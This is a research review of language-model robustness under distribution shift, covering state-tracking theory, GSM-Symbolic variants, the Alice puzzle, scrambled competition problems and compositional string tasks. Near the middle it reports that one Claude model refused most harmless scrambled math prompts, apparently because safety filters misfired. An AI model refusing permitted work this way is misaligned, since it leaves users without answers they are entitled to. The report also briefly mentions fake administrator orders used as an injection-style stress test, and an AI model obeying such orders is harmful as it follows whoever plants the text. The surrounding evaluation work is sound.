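# How robust language-model reasoning is under distribution shift, and the limits on state tracking in transformers

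## Background: transformers, state tracking and kinds of distribution shift

A language model is a computer program that continues a text by computing a likely next piece from the words so far. Almost all large language models in use today are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. These models can solve problems in mathematics, logic and programming, some of them very hard, but researchers disagree about how far this ability extends beyond the kinds of problems used in training. Distribution shift is a difference between the problems a model is trained on and those it is tested on. A test problem is out-of-distribution (OOD) when training did not cover its kind, structure or length.

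State tracking means working out the current state of something from its starting state and a sequence of updates. Readers do this when they follow a stolen letter through a detective story, and programmers do it when they work out what a variable holds at line 200. The task is simple enough that mathematicians can prove what a given kind of network can and cannot do with it, which is rare for anything that resembles reasoning.

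### From a text to its next token

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard account, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) set out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in and outputs one vector per token, and has two parts.

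Attention, the first part, moves information between positions. The layer computes three further vectors from each vector it receives: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it compares the query at *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*, which gives a score for each:

score(*i*, *j*) = query(*i*) · key(*j*) / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by one more matrix, and adds the result to the vector at *i*. If one score is much higher than the rest, the position draws nearly all its new information from a single earlier token, while equal scores give it an average over the whole text so far. The second part, a feedforward network, transforms each vector separately and moves no information between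 positions.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to choose the next token. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the procedure. The matrices in the layers consist of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good and that normally stay fixed afterwards.

A pass is one run through the model's layers. Designers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so a text of ten thousand tokens gets more vectors than a text of ten, but the same number of layers. Theorists call this fixed depth. Each layer can use results only from the layers below it, so when each operation in a chain needs the result of the one before, the longest chain a single pass can complete is about as long as the number of layers.

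A model can get around this by writing, because each token it produces enters the next pass at the bottom of the stack, where all the layers can work on it again. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out and reads back before it answers. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trace the method to work from 2022 in which a short request in the prompt for step-by-step thinking was enough to produce such steps. Developers have since trained language models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering, often checking and correcting earlier steps.

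### Five cups and a list of swaps

Five cups stand in a row with a ball under each: red, blue, green, yellow and white. Each update swaps the balls under two cups, and the task is to work out which ball is under each cup after a list of updates. The puzzle has the same three parts as every test task in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025): a starting state, a series of elementary updates, and a question about the final state. Here is a list of four swaps, worked by hand.

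| | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red | blue | green | yellow | white |
| Swap cups 1 and 2 | blue | red | green | yellow | white |
| Swap cups 2 and 5 | blue | white | green | yellow | red |
| Swap cups 3 and 4 | blue | white | yellow | green | red |
| Swap cups 1 and 5 | red | white | yellow | green | blue |

The red ball moves three times and ends where it began. You can't tell this from the last swap alone, because the result of "swap cups 1 and 5" depends on what the earlier swaps put under those cups. The order of the swaps also matters. If the first two had been made in the opposite order, the red ball would have been under cup 2 after them instead of cup 5.

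The combined effect of the whole list is to exchange the contents of cups 2 and 5, exchange those of cups 3 and 4, and leave cup 1 alone. Any list of swaps, however long, is equivalent to one of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. Mathematicians call this collection of rearrangements S5, and computing the combined effect of a sequence of updates drawn from a fixed set is a word problem (the "word" is the sequence). *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a list of ball swaps like this one as its standard hard case and a light switch as its easy case. To know whether the light is on, one needs only to know whether the number of flips was odd or even, and their order doesn't matter.

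The cup puzzle matters because other tasks contain it. Merrill and colleagues show how to encode it in a sequence of chess moves, a few lines of Python and a story about people who trade coins. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates by the program statement they resemble. A program can set a value permanently (`let x = 4`), overwrite it later (`x = 2`), change it in terms of itself (`x = x + 3`), or exchange two variables (`(x, y) = (y, x)`). The exchange is the most general of the four, and it is the kind of update used in the cup puzzle. The same paper suggests that the simpler kinds may be more typical of what people ask of language models, so a model that has trouble with the cup puzzle may still be able to track what happens in an ordinary document.

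With a chain of thought, a model can write out the table row by row, and each new row needs only the row above it and one swap. Otherwise, it has to produce the bottom row directly. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights sequences of just two rearrangements of five items. It got 96 of 100 right when it wrote intermediate steps, but only 3 of 100 when it had to answer at once. In the latter case, it typically repeated the latest update as if that were the new state.

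### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a model has trained on lists of up to ten swaps, always about balls and cups. A test can differ from the training data in wording, structure or length.

Changing the wording or numbers leaves the underlying problem the same. In a puzzle about swapping cups, for example, the cups could be labeled with letters or replaced by five people swapping rooms. Two of the three tasks that Rezaee and colleagues built differ in this way. In one, people in a line trade places, and in the other, people trade the objects they are holding. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) lists several more changes that preserve meaning, including a different layout, irrelevant extra material, and stress on the instructions.

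Under a change of structure, the model must apply familiar operations in an unfamiliar arrangement. The list might include a condition ("swap cups 1 and 2 only if the red ball is under cup 4"), or the model might be given the final row and have to work out the first. Zhao and colleagues built a simple version of this test from two operations on strings of letters, one that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and one that rotates the string by one position. They train the model on some ordered pairs of operations and then test it on a pair it has not seen. A milder change keeps the procedure the same but alters the shape of the data. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trains a model to build search trees, which store sorted items, and then varies how lopsided the trees are. The trained model beat its untrained base at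 every setting, but this does not show that it lost no accuracy as the trees changed.

In a length shift, test inputs are longer than any in training, such as a list of a hundred swaps when training stopped at ten. Staying correct on these longer inputs is called length generalization. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, measure it by training small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and testing them on sizes up to 256. For state tracking, the number of updates matters rather than the length of the text, which can grow without adding updates if there is irrelevant text between the swaps.

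In statistical terms, all three are mostly covariate shift, which Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, define as a change in how often each input occurs while the right answer to each input stays the same. Zhao and colleagues measure the size of a shift by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to the same set of problems. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The researchers prove that, if *B* is the largest possible error on a problem, the expected test error is at most the training error plus 2*B* times this distance, plus a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

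That guarantee is uninformative in the disputed case, where every test list is longer than every training list. The distance between the training and test data is then 1, so the theorem's upper bound on the error is above 2*B*, even though no error can exceed *B*. This distance is the same for a model that has learned to carry out swaps one at a time and a model that has memorized its training lists, but only the second has to fail on the longer lists. The distance therefore can't show whether a model will fail without some knowledge of the method it learned in training.

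### What is new to a model with undisclosed training data

All of this depends on knowing what the model was trained on, and nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial models has that knowledge. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for experiments in which researchers suppose that the test data differ from the training data but have no way to check.

Disclosure has not helped much so far. California has required a high-level summary of training data since January 2026, and the European Union requires one that is "sufficiently detailed". Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, finds the early results vague. OpenAI's statement, for example, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026),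 the European template covers types of source and how the provider processed them. Answers at that level cannot show whether a model was trained on shuffled-cup problems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year and that training data is among the most opaque topics.

The cup puzzle shows how hard it is to tell whether a test is new to a model. Puzzles about people who swap objects have been in BIG-bench, a public test collection, for years, so a current model has quite possibly seen many. There are ten possible swaps of two cups, so there are 10,000 lists of four swaps, and a training set could contain all of them. There are 10^1000 lists of a thousand swaps, so a freshly generated one is certainly new as a text. But it may not be a new kind of problem for the model, because a developer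 can generate long practice lists as easily as a tester can.

Researchers train their own models when they want to be certain what the training data contained. Zhao and colleagues do so explicitly to avoid leakage from unknown data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) argues that truly out-of-distribution data are hard to define for a model with massive pretraining, so it trains a small model on children's stories free of typing errors and then introduces the errors. Results from small models are less relevant to large pretrained ones, though, and Altabaa and colleagues found that the two behave differently on the same tasks. Evidence about robustness therefore tends to come either from small models with known training data or from widely used models for which it is uncertain whether the test data were new.

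### Expressible, learned, reliable

Arguments about whether transformers "can" track state often conflate three questions. A task is expressible if some setting of the weights would solve it at every length. It is learned if training arrives at such a setting. It is reliable if the trained model consistently carries out the method correctly. Theorems mostly concern expressibility. For the cups, they show that, assuming a standard conjecture, no setting of the weights would let a transformer of fixed depth solve the task at every length in a single pass.

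Even when a transformer can express a solution to a task, training may not find it. One example is parity, the light-switch problem of determining whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs an eight-layer transformer, with an idealized form of attention, that solves parity. But when Altabaa and colleagues trained real transformers on parity, the models failed to fit even their training examples. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) offers an explanation. On long inputs, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely has many strings for which flipping any one digit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, because every flip changes the answer, and the paper proves that transformers therefore cannot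 learn it through training once the inputs are long enough.

The method a transformer learns can also depend on its training examples. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) study transformers trained to tell whether a path joins two points in a network. A simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve this problem exactly for networks in which no two connected points are more than 3^*L* links apart. When most training networks were within that limit, the model learned the exact procedure. Training networks that exceeded the limit pushed it towards a brittle rule of thumb based on how many links each point has.

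The distinction also means that a theorem about arbitrarily long lists can't explain failures on very short ones. Lee's 27-billion-weight model missed nearly every sequence of two rearrangements when it answered immediately. There are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 such sequences, and a table of their results would fit easily into the weights. Training either hadn't stored that table or hadn't stored it in a form the model could use on demand.

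When it wrote out its steps, the same model got every sequence of 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements right, so it clearly had a working method, but it applied that method less reliably to longer sequences. It got every intermediate state right in 6 of 8 sequences of 128 rearrangements, and in 1 of 4 sequences of 256. Stronger models stay accurate on longer lists. Lee also gave ten models lists of 1,000 room swaps among five people, with no tools allowed. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered all five lists correctly, while four of the others answered none correctly. Five lists per model is a small sample, and one of the five ended in its starting arrangement, so a model that ignored every swap would have got it right.

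## Familiar problems with changed wording, numbers or layout

Researchers can look for shallow learning even when they don't know what a model was trained on. They change a problem's names, numbers or layout, keep its logic the same, and compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. A model with a general method should do about equally well on both. If it does worse on the altered version, it may have relied on something that the change removed, such as a familiar phrase or a memorized answer. The altered version may also simply be harder, which a careful test has to rule out.

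Much of this work starts from GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, and turns some of them into templates. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one in full. A cook peels a certain number of shrimps a minute and sautés them in batches that each take a certain number of minutes, and the question is how long a given total will take. The cook's name, the food and the four numbers can all change, provided that the total divides evenly by the number peeled per minute and by the batch size. The solution always has the same form:

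time = total / (number peeled per minute) + (total / batch size) × (minutes per batch)

Peeling 120 shrimps at 6 a minute takes 20 minutes, and 4 batches of 30 at 10 minutes each take another 40, so the answer is 60 minutes. For 150 onions, with 10 peeled a minute and batches of 25 that take 8 minutes each, the same calculation gives 15 + 6 × 8 = 63 minutes.

### GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluation

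This template comes from GSM-Symbolic, a test that Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of each. They ran 25 models on the originals and the 5,000 variants, and reported that accuracy consistently fell on the variants. The small model phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4%, and the larger Gemma 2 27B from 92% to 88.3%. In a separate experiment, they added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the shrimp problem, it might say that ten of the shrimps are smaller than the rest. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, one such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

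Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment and argue that this conclusion was premature. Their first objection is that the scores are noisy. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 problems. The standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, so about 95 times in 100 the score will fall between 84% and 96%. A drop from 90% to 87% could easily be due to chance. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 points.

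Generating 5,000 variants doesn't remove this noise, because the other half of the comparison is still 100 originals. The variants are also not 5,000 independent problems. A model that finds the shrimp template hard will probably miss many of its 50 versions. Długosz and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *u* + *b* × variant

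Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *a* is the overall level, *u* is the adjustment for the template, and "variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. *b* measures how much changing the names and numbers alters the odds of success. To test whether *b* differed reliably from zero, the researchers randomly resampled the templates 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and refitted the model each time.

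They tested 20 of the original 25 models. All 20 have between 2 and 27 billion weights, and all are open-weight, which means that anyone can download them. Nineteen scored lower on the variants, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of about 5 points. For only eight of them was the drop statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But 20 tests at that level should produce about one false alarm by chance alone. After a standard correction for this (the Holm–Bonferroni method), only phi-2 still had a significant drop. A few of the results:

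| Model | Originals | Variants | *p*-value | Corrected *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 |
| Gemma 2 27B (tuned for instructions) | 90.0% | 87.6% | 0.378 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 33.0% | 35.5% | 0.511 | 1.000 |

A drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and it would be odd for 19 of 20 models to do worse if the variants made no difference. But the 20 results aren't independent, because every model was tested on the same 100 originals and the same variants. Anything peculiar to those texts would push all the scores in the same direction.

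One such peculiarity is that the numbers in the variants tend to be larger than those in the originals. The share of numbers below a given value differs between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues added a term for number size to their statistical model, which rises by one whenever a number in the problem becomes ten times as large. Larger numbers predicted more errors in four of the eight language models with significant drops. After the researchers allowed for number size, the drop remained significant in only four of the eight, even without the correction for multiple tests.

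For phi-2, making one number ten times as large cut the odds of a correct answer by about a quarter. Its drop in accuracy on the variants remained after the adjustment for number size, but disappeared when the researchers had it write a short Python function for a computer to run. It then got 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants right. This suggests that phi-2 could usually work out which calculation to do, and that its extra mistakes came from carrying out the calculation. Długosz and colleagues don't think such mistakes should count as reasoning errors.

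The format of the prompt affected some models more than new numbers did. Each question came after eight solved examples. When the researchers reworded the solutions in those examples, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21%, and the model returned many empty answers. The re-evaluation did not cover the 2024 paper's tests with irrelevant clauses or its tests of OpenAI's commercial models.

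### Unlucky numbers

An average over random variants can hide versions that a model nearly always gets wrong. Mondorf and colleagues tested seven open-weight models from 2024 to find such versions. For each template, they collected 200 correct responses from a model and recorded its internal vectors while it wrote them. They then changed the names and numbers in a problem one at a time, kept the 16 versions whose responses looked least like the correct ones, and repeated this for 15 rounds.

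On the variants from this search, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy was 17.6% below its score on the original problems, compared with 9.7% below on random variants. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust, with a drop of 2.3% on the variants from the search. These drops show how uneven performance can be within one template. They do not estimate how often a user would see an error, because the search deliberately selects responses that look wrong. After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B got every selected version wrong for at least half of the 100 templates.

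Extra training on problem variants that a model has failed improves its accuracy, and harder variants help more. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on variants it had failed and tested it on templates left out of that training. Its accuracy rose from 69% to 73% after training on the easiest third of those variants, and to 83% after training on the hardest third.

Larger numbers can't explain every failure. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) made small changes and avoided large values. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, writes out the formula behind a problem and proposes new numbers for it. A program checks that the formula gives the right answer to the original problem, computes the new answer, and edits the text. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in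 May, for a total of 72. The altered version changes this to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36.

On 732 altered GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS 120B scored 87.8%, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.6%, and Gemma 4 31B scored 74.2%. On two collections of shorter, simpler problems, all three scored between 96.6% and 100%.

Barker and colleagues report drops of 12 to 26 points on GSM8K, measured from a baseline of 100%. That baseline is fair only for GPT-OSS, because they chose the originals from problems it had answered correctly. The other two models had solved 83% and 81% of the full set of 2,000 originals. The selection also favors easy problems. On one of the simpler collections, Gemma 4 scored higher on the altered problems (98.3%) than on the full set of originals (94.5%). The 12-point drop for GPT-OSS may also be partly an artifact, because some of its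 correct answers to the originals could have been lucky. Some altered problems may also be faulty, since automatic checks rejected more than 60% of the GSM8K candidates and nobody checked all the rest by hand.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem with almost no arithmetic. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, since Alice is also his sister. The researchers wrote four versions with different numbers, none above seven, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times.

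GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version of the problem and almost never on another. Noise can't explain a difference this large, because the standard error over 60 attempts at the same text is at most 6.5 points. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o got 59% right, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other models were well below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer.

The study also rules out several simple explanations with three control problems, which begin in the same way but ask how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last has the same answer as the original question. Models that almost always failed the original did well on the controls, and the large swings in accuracy between versions mostly disappeared. These models could evidently read the numbers, add them and recognize Alice as a girl. They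 had trouble combining those steps to count sisters from the brother's perspective, and it is still unclear why this depended on the particular numbers.

Nezhurina and colleagues provide stronger evidence of fragility than GSM-Symbolic does, but their evidence is narrower because it rests on a handful of versions of a few related puzzles. They name this lack of variety as a key limitation.

Reasoning models did better but were still not fully reliable. On a version of the puzzle about male and female friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% and OpenAI's o1-mini 53%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored only 0.3%, although it had scored 73% on far harder competition problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the friends puzzle and two more difficult ones, and their scores varied little between versions.

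### Paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant text

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* covers a wider range of changes to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. It keeps the original numbers and applies each kind of change at up to five levels of severity, for a total of 4,473 tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from four models released in 2024 and 2025. The scores in every row except the first give more weight to texts that changed more.

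| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Longer text with inessential detail | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

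The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost at most about three points from any change except conflicting instructions. Irrelevant sentences barely affected them but lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 21 points. This suggests that not all language models are distracted by extra text, although the test differs from the 2024 experiment, in which the added clauses were meant to look relevant.

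The mildest of the conflicting instructions hinted at using the wrong operation, and the strongest was a fake order from an administrator. A model that obeys such an order gets the problem wrong, but it may have erred in choosing whom to obey rather than in its mathematical reasoning.

The same study altered problems so that they had no answer and the correct response was to say so. The three commercial models, which include o4-mini, usually pointed out when essential information was missing. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, they flagged it in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise tended to carry out the usual calculation and return a number. The small Phi-4-mini did better, flagging 47%. A model can therefore be very consistent under rewording and still apply a familiar calculation where it makes no sense.

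### Scrambled competition problems

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much more drastic changes to much harder problems. They took the 2024 and 2025 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and rewrote them in 13 ways. Every transformation is reversible and leaves the mathematics alone. They fall into four groups:

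- Word substitutions insert "not not" before words, replace terms with their opposites, or wrap them in meaningless labels.
- Interleaving mixes two problems line by line, word by word or letter by letter, and the model must solve only the first.
- Reversals change the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the letters within each word.
- Grids lay the text out in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or back and forth along rows or columns.

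The prompt explains the rule wherever there is something to decode. The model has to recover the problem and then solve it.

The drop in accuracy, averaged over the 13 transformations, varied widely across the eight models. It was 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the five open-weight reasoning models, it was 47% for Qwen3 30B and 53% for Nemotron 7B. Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar drop of 52%, but for a different reason.

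Claude refused most of the prompts that required it to manipulate individual characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions, although they did not test this. Refusals should count in a measure of reliability because they leave the user without an answer. But they don't show whether the model could have solved the problem, so the 52% figure isn't evidence about Claude's mathematical reasoning.

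Wrong answers from the open-weight models also need careful interpretation. Qwen3 30B and a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% when two problems were mixed letter by letter or when the text ran in a zigzag. These layouts break up the tokens in which a model normally receives text, and a model that can't restore the text can't start on the mathematics. On the 2024 problems, Gemini's score fell from 99% when the text ran back and forth along rows to 65% when it ran up and down columns, and Qwen3's fell from 16% to about 1%. Some attempts reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens, which the study counts as a wrong answer. Nemotron 7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average for the rectangle layout and got no answers right.

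All eight models did relatively well with the word substitutions, which leave the text readable. The large drops are therefore better evidence of trouble decoding unusual text than of fragile mathematical reasoning.

Golikov and colleagues ran a second test with ordinary text, so the models had nothing to decode. They put several unrelated problems into one prompt and scored only the answer to the last. All five open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate on the last problem when others came before it. The commercial models lost less accuracy.

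Golikov and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call attention dilution. In the open-weight models they examined, 10% to 16.5% of the attention weight in the middle and late layers went to the earlier, irrelevant problems while the model was solving the last one. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they did not reduce that attention and check whether accuracy recovered. Long outputs also bring other sources of error, and some responses hit the token limit. The researchers call the dilution a structural limitation of standard attention, but the commercial models did better, which suggests that training or design can at least reduce the decline.

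### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain test problems or close copies of them. It is an obvious alternative to reasoning ability as an explanation for high scores, and Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic partly to detect it. Contamination can also explain why scores drop on new variants. Suppose a model can solve 80% of problems of a certain kind without relying on memorized answers, but has memorized enough answers to score 88% on a public test. If it then scores 80% on fresh variants, the drop comes from losing the benefit of those memorized answers, and its method may be just as reliable as it was on the original problems.

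Comparing new versions of a problem with each other can help separate the two explanations. Memorizing the originals can make a model do better on old problems than on new ones, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 would nearly always solve one new version of the Alice problem and almost never solve another, or why a search can find new versions that are much harder than random ones. Both results suggest that the models' method of solving these problems is uneven.

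Nezhurina and colleagues also tested for contamination more directly. They released the Alice problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June, solved nearly every version of it, including one with Bob in place of Alice. Its accuracy fell steeply on a similar, not yet published problem that features both Alice and Bob. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its scores rose from almost zero to nearly perfect on most versions, but it still did poorly on the problem with both names.

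The experiment with Llama shows that contamination can produce this pattern, but it can't show that contamination caused the pattern in Claude, whose training data are not public. A month is also a short time for a newly published puzzle to get into the training data of a finished model, although the data could already have included similar puzzles.

Training the Llama model on some versions of a template improved its scores across that template's versions, so new numbers alone don't make a problem new. A high score on GSM-Symbolic today could therefore come from practice on variants generated from its public templates. A score gained this way may still reflect general learning, because in the experiment by Mondorf and colleagues, training on hard variants also improved accuracy on templates outside the training set.

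### Older, open-weight and frontier models

The small open-weight models of 2023 and 2024 appear to lose a modest amount of accuracy on average when names and numbers change, partly because some of the new numbers are larger. This loss does not justify the conclusion that these models cannot reason. The more serious problem is that a model with a respectable average may fail consistently on a particular set of numbers. The best commercial models of early 2024 showed the same weakness on the Alice problem.

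Newer open-weight reasoning models solve more of these problems, but a high score on competition mathematics is still weak evidence that a model will solve simple puzzles reliably. These models are also much worse than commercial ones at reading scrambled text and keeping several problems apart, which may matter in applications with messy or crowded input.

Frontier models look far more robust. Paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant sentences barely affected o4-mini in 2025, and by early 2026 GPT-5.4 could usually unscramble a competition problem and then solve it. Newer models have since replaced both. There is less evidence about how frontier models respond to changed numbers. Długosz, Mondorf, Barker and their colleagues tested only open-weight models, and Nezhurina and colleagues tested commercial models, but none newer than 2025. These studies can't show whether a current frontier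 model still reliably fails on certain sets of numbers, as GPT-4 did.

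## Problems that need new combinations of steps or new ideas

A model that can solve a problem with new names and numbers may still be repeating a solution it has practiced. Problems with a new structure test this more directly, and open research problems may also need an idea that nobody has written down. Results from these two kinds of test seem at first to conflict. Small transformers that had practiced a letter operation paired with other operations have failed to apply it twice in a row, but in 2026 much larger models proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

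### Two operations on strings of letters

The failures with letters come from DataAlchemy, the test in which Zhao and colleagues combine two operations that this report calls "replace" and "move". Replace shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Move rotates the string by one place, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each problem consists of a string and a pair of operations. The model writes the result of the first operation and then the final answer, so for "replace, move" on APPL it should write NCCY and then CCYN. The models had up to 3 billion weights and trained only on such examples.

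They compared four conditions:

| Condition | Pairs in training (example) | Pair in the test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair | replace, replace | replace, replace | 100% |
| New pair of practiced operations | replace, replace; replace, move; move, replace | move, move | 0.01% |
| One practiced and one unseen operation | replace, replace | replace, move | 0% |
| Only unseen operations | replace, replace | move, move | 0% |

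A response is fully correct only if the intermediate string and the answer both match exactly.

The failures with unseen operations are weak evidence about reasoning, because a model that was never trained on the symbol for "move" cannot work out what it means, and neither could a person. The new pair of practiced operations is a fairer test, because the model has used "move" in both first and second place. On this test, the model wrote the intermediate string correctly every time, but its final answer was almost always wrong.

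Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model reproduces the closest pattern in its training data. This fits another of their results, in which a model trained only on "replace, move" and tested on "move, replace" always got the intermediate string wrong and the final answer right. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that ignored the new order and still applied "replace, move" would get these scores.

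But because order doesn't matter, the model can also fit the training data without learning to compose the steps. Suppose it trains on "replace, move", "move, replace" and "move, move", and the test is "replace, replace". In training, APPL becomes CCYN whenever "replace" appears. A model can therefore get every training answer right by using a shortcut for problems that contain "replace", which is to change all the letters and move the first one to the end. On the test problem, this shortcut gives CCYN, but the correct answer is APPL, because shifting each letter 13 places through the alphabet twice brings it back to where it started. Zhao and colleagues ran this version too, and the model again wrote perfect intermediate strings but almost no correct answers.

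An experiment in the appendix adds an operation that reverses the string. Order matters when a problem combines "move" with "reverse", so the shortcut no longer works. The share of fully correct responses rose to 6.7% for "move, move" and 9.2% for "reverse, reverse". These shares are still low, so the coincidence was not the only problem. But each model still saw only three pairs in training, and learning a separate procedure for each pair may be as easy as learning one general method.

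Theory suggests that variety matters here. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks with *T* steps, each drawn from *D* possible operations, which gives *D*^*T* tasks. It proves that training on a number roughly proportional to *D* can be enough to learn them all. With ten operations and five steps, there are 100,000 tasks, but the number needed for training is about ten times a constant and some logarithmic factors. With two operations and two steps, there are only four tasks, so learning a general method has little advantage over learning each task separately.

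In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found that other small transformers generalized from a small amount of training data to exponentially many combinations of operations. The models did better when they wrote out intermediate results, and they failed on some combinations when the training data favored particular orders. DataAlchemy's result therefore applies to certain training sets and does not show that transformers in general can't combine steps.

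The DataAlchemy models also recovered very quickly with further training, even when as little as 0.015% of the examples used the new pair. Each string has its own answer, so the models can't have memorized them all from so few examples. They evidently already had most of what they needed to carry out the new pair, but the original training had not led them to use it.

### What the DataAlchemy bound can prove

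Zhao and colleagues support their view that the gap between training and test data governs the success of written reasoning with the theorem described earlier, which limits the test error by the total variation distance, Δ. In full, it states that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B* √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

where *B* is again the largest possible error on one problem and *n* is the number of training examples.

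The theorem gives an upper bound, so it can guarantee that the error is small but not that it is large. The bound is uninformative by the time Δ reaches one half, long before the distributions separate completely, because the middle term alone then equals *B*. In the experiments with new pairs, Δ is 1, so the observed 0.01% neither confirms nor contradicts the theorem.

The last term, which accounts for the luck of the training sample, has a separate problem. It is valid for a model chosen before looking at the data, but training chooses the model because it fits the data. A model that stores 10,000 training examples in a table and answers everything else incorrectly has zero training error. If the test problems come from the same distribution, Δ is also zero, and the formula limits the test error to about 1.2% of *B* with 95% confidence. But if problems seldom repeat, this model gets nearly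 all of them wrong. The usual remedy, which the theorem lacks, is an extra term that grows with the flexibility of the set of models training can choose from.

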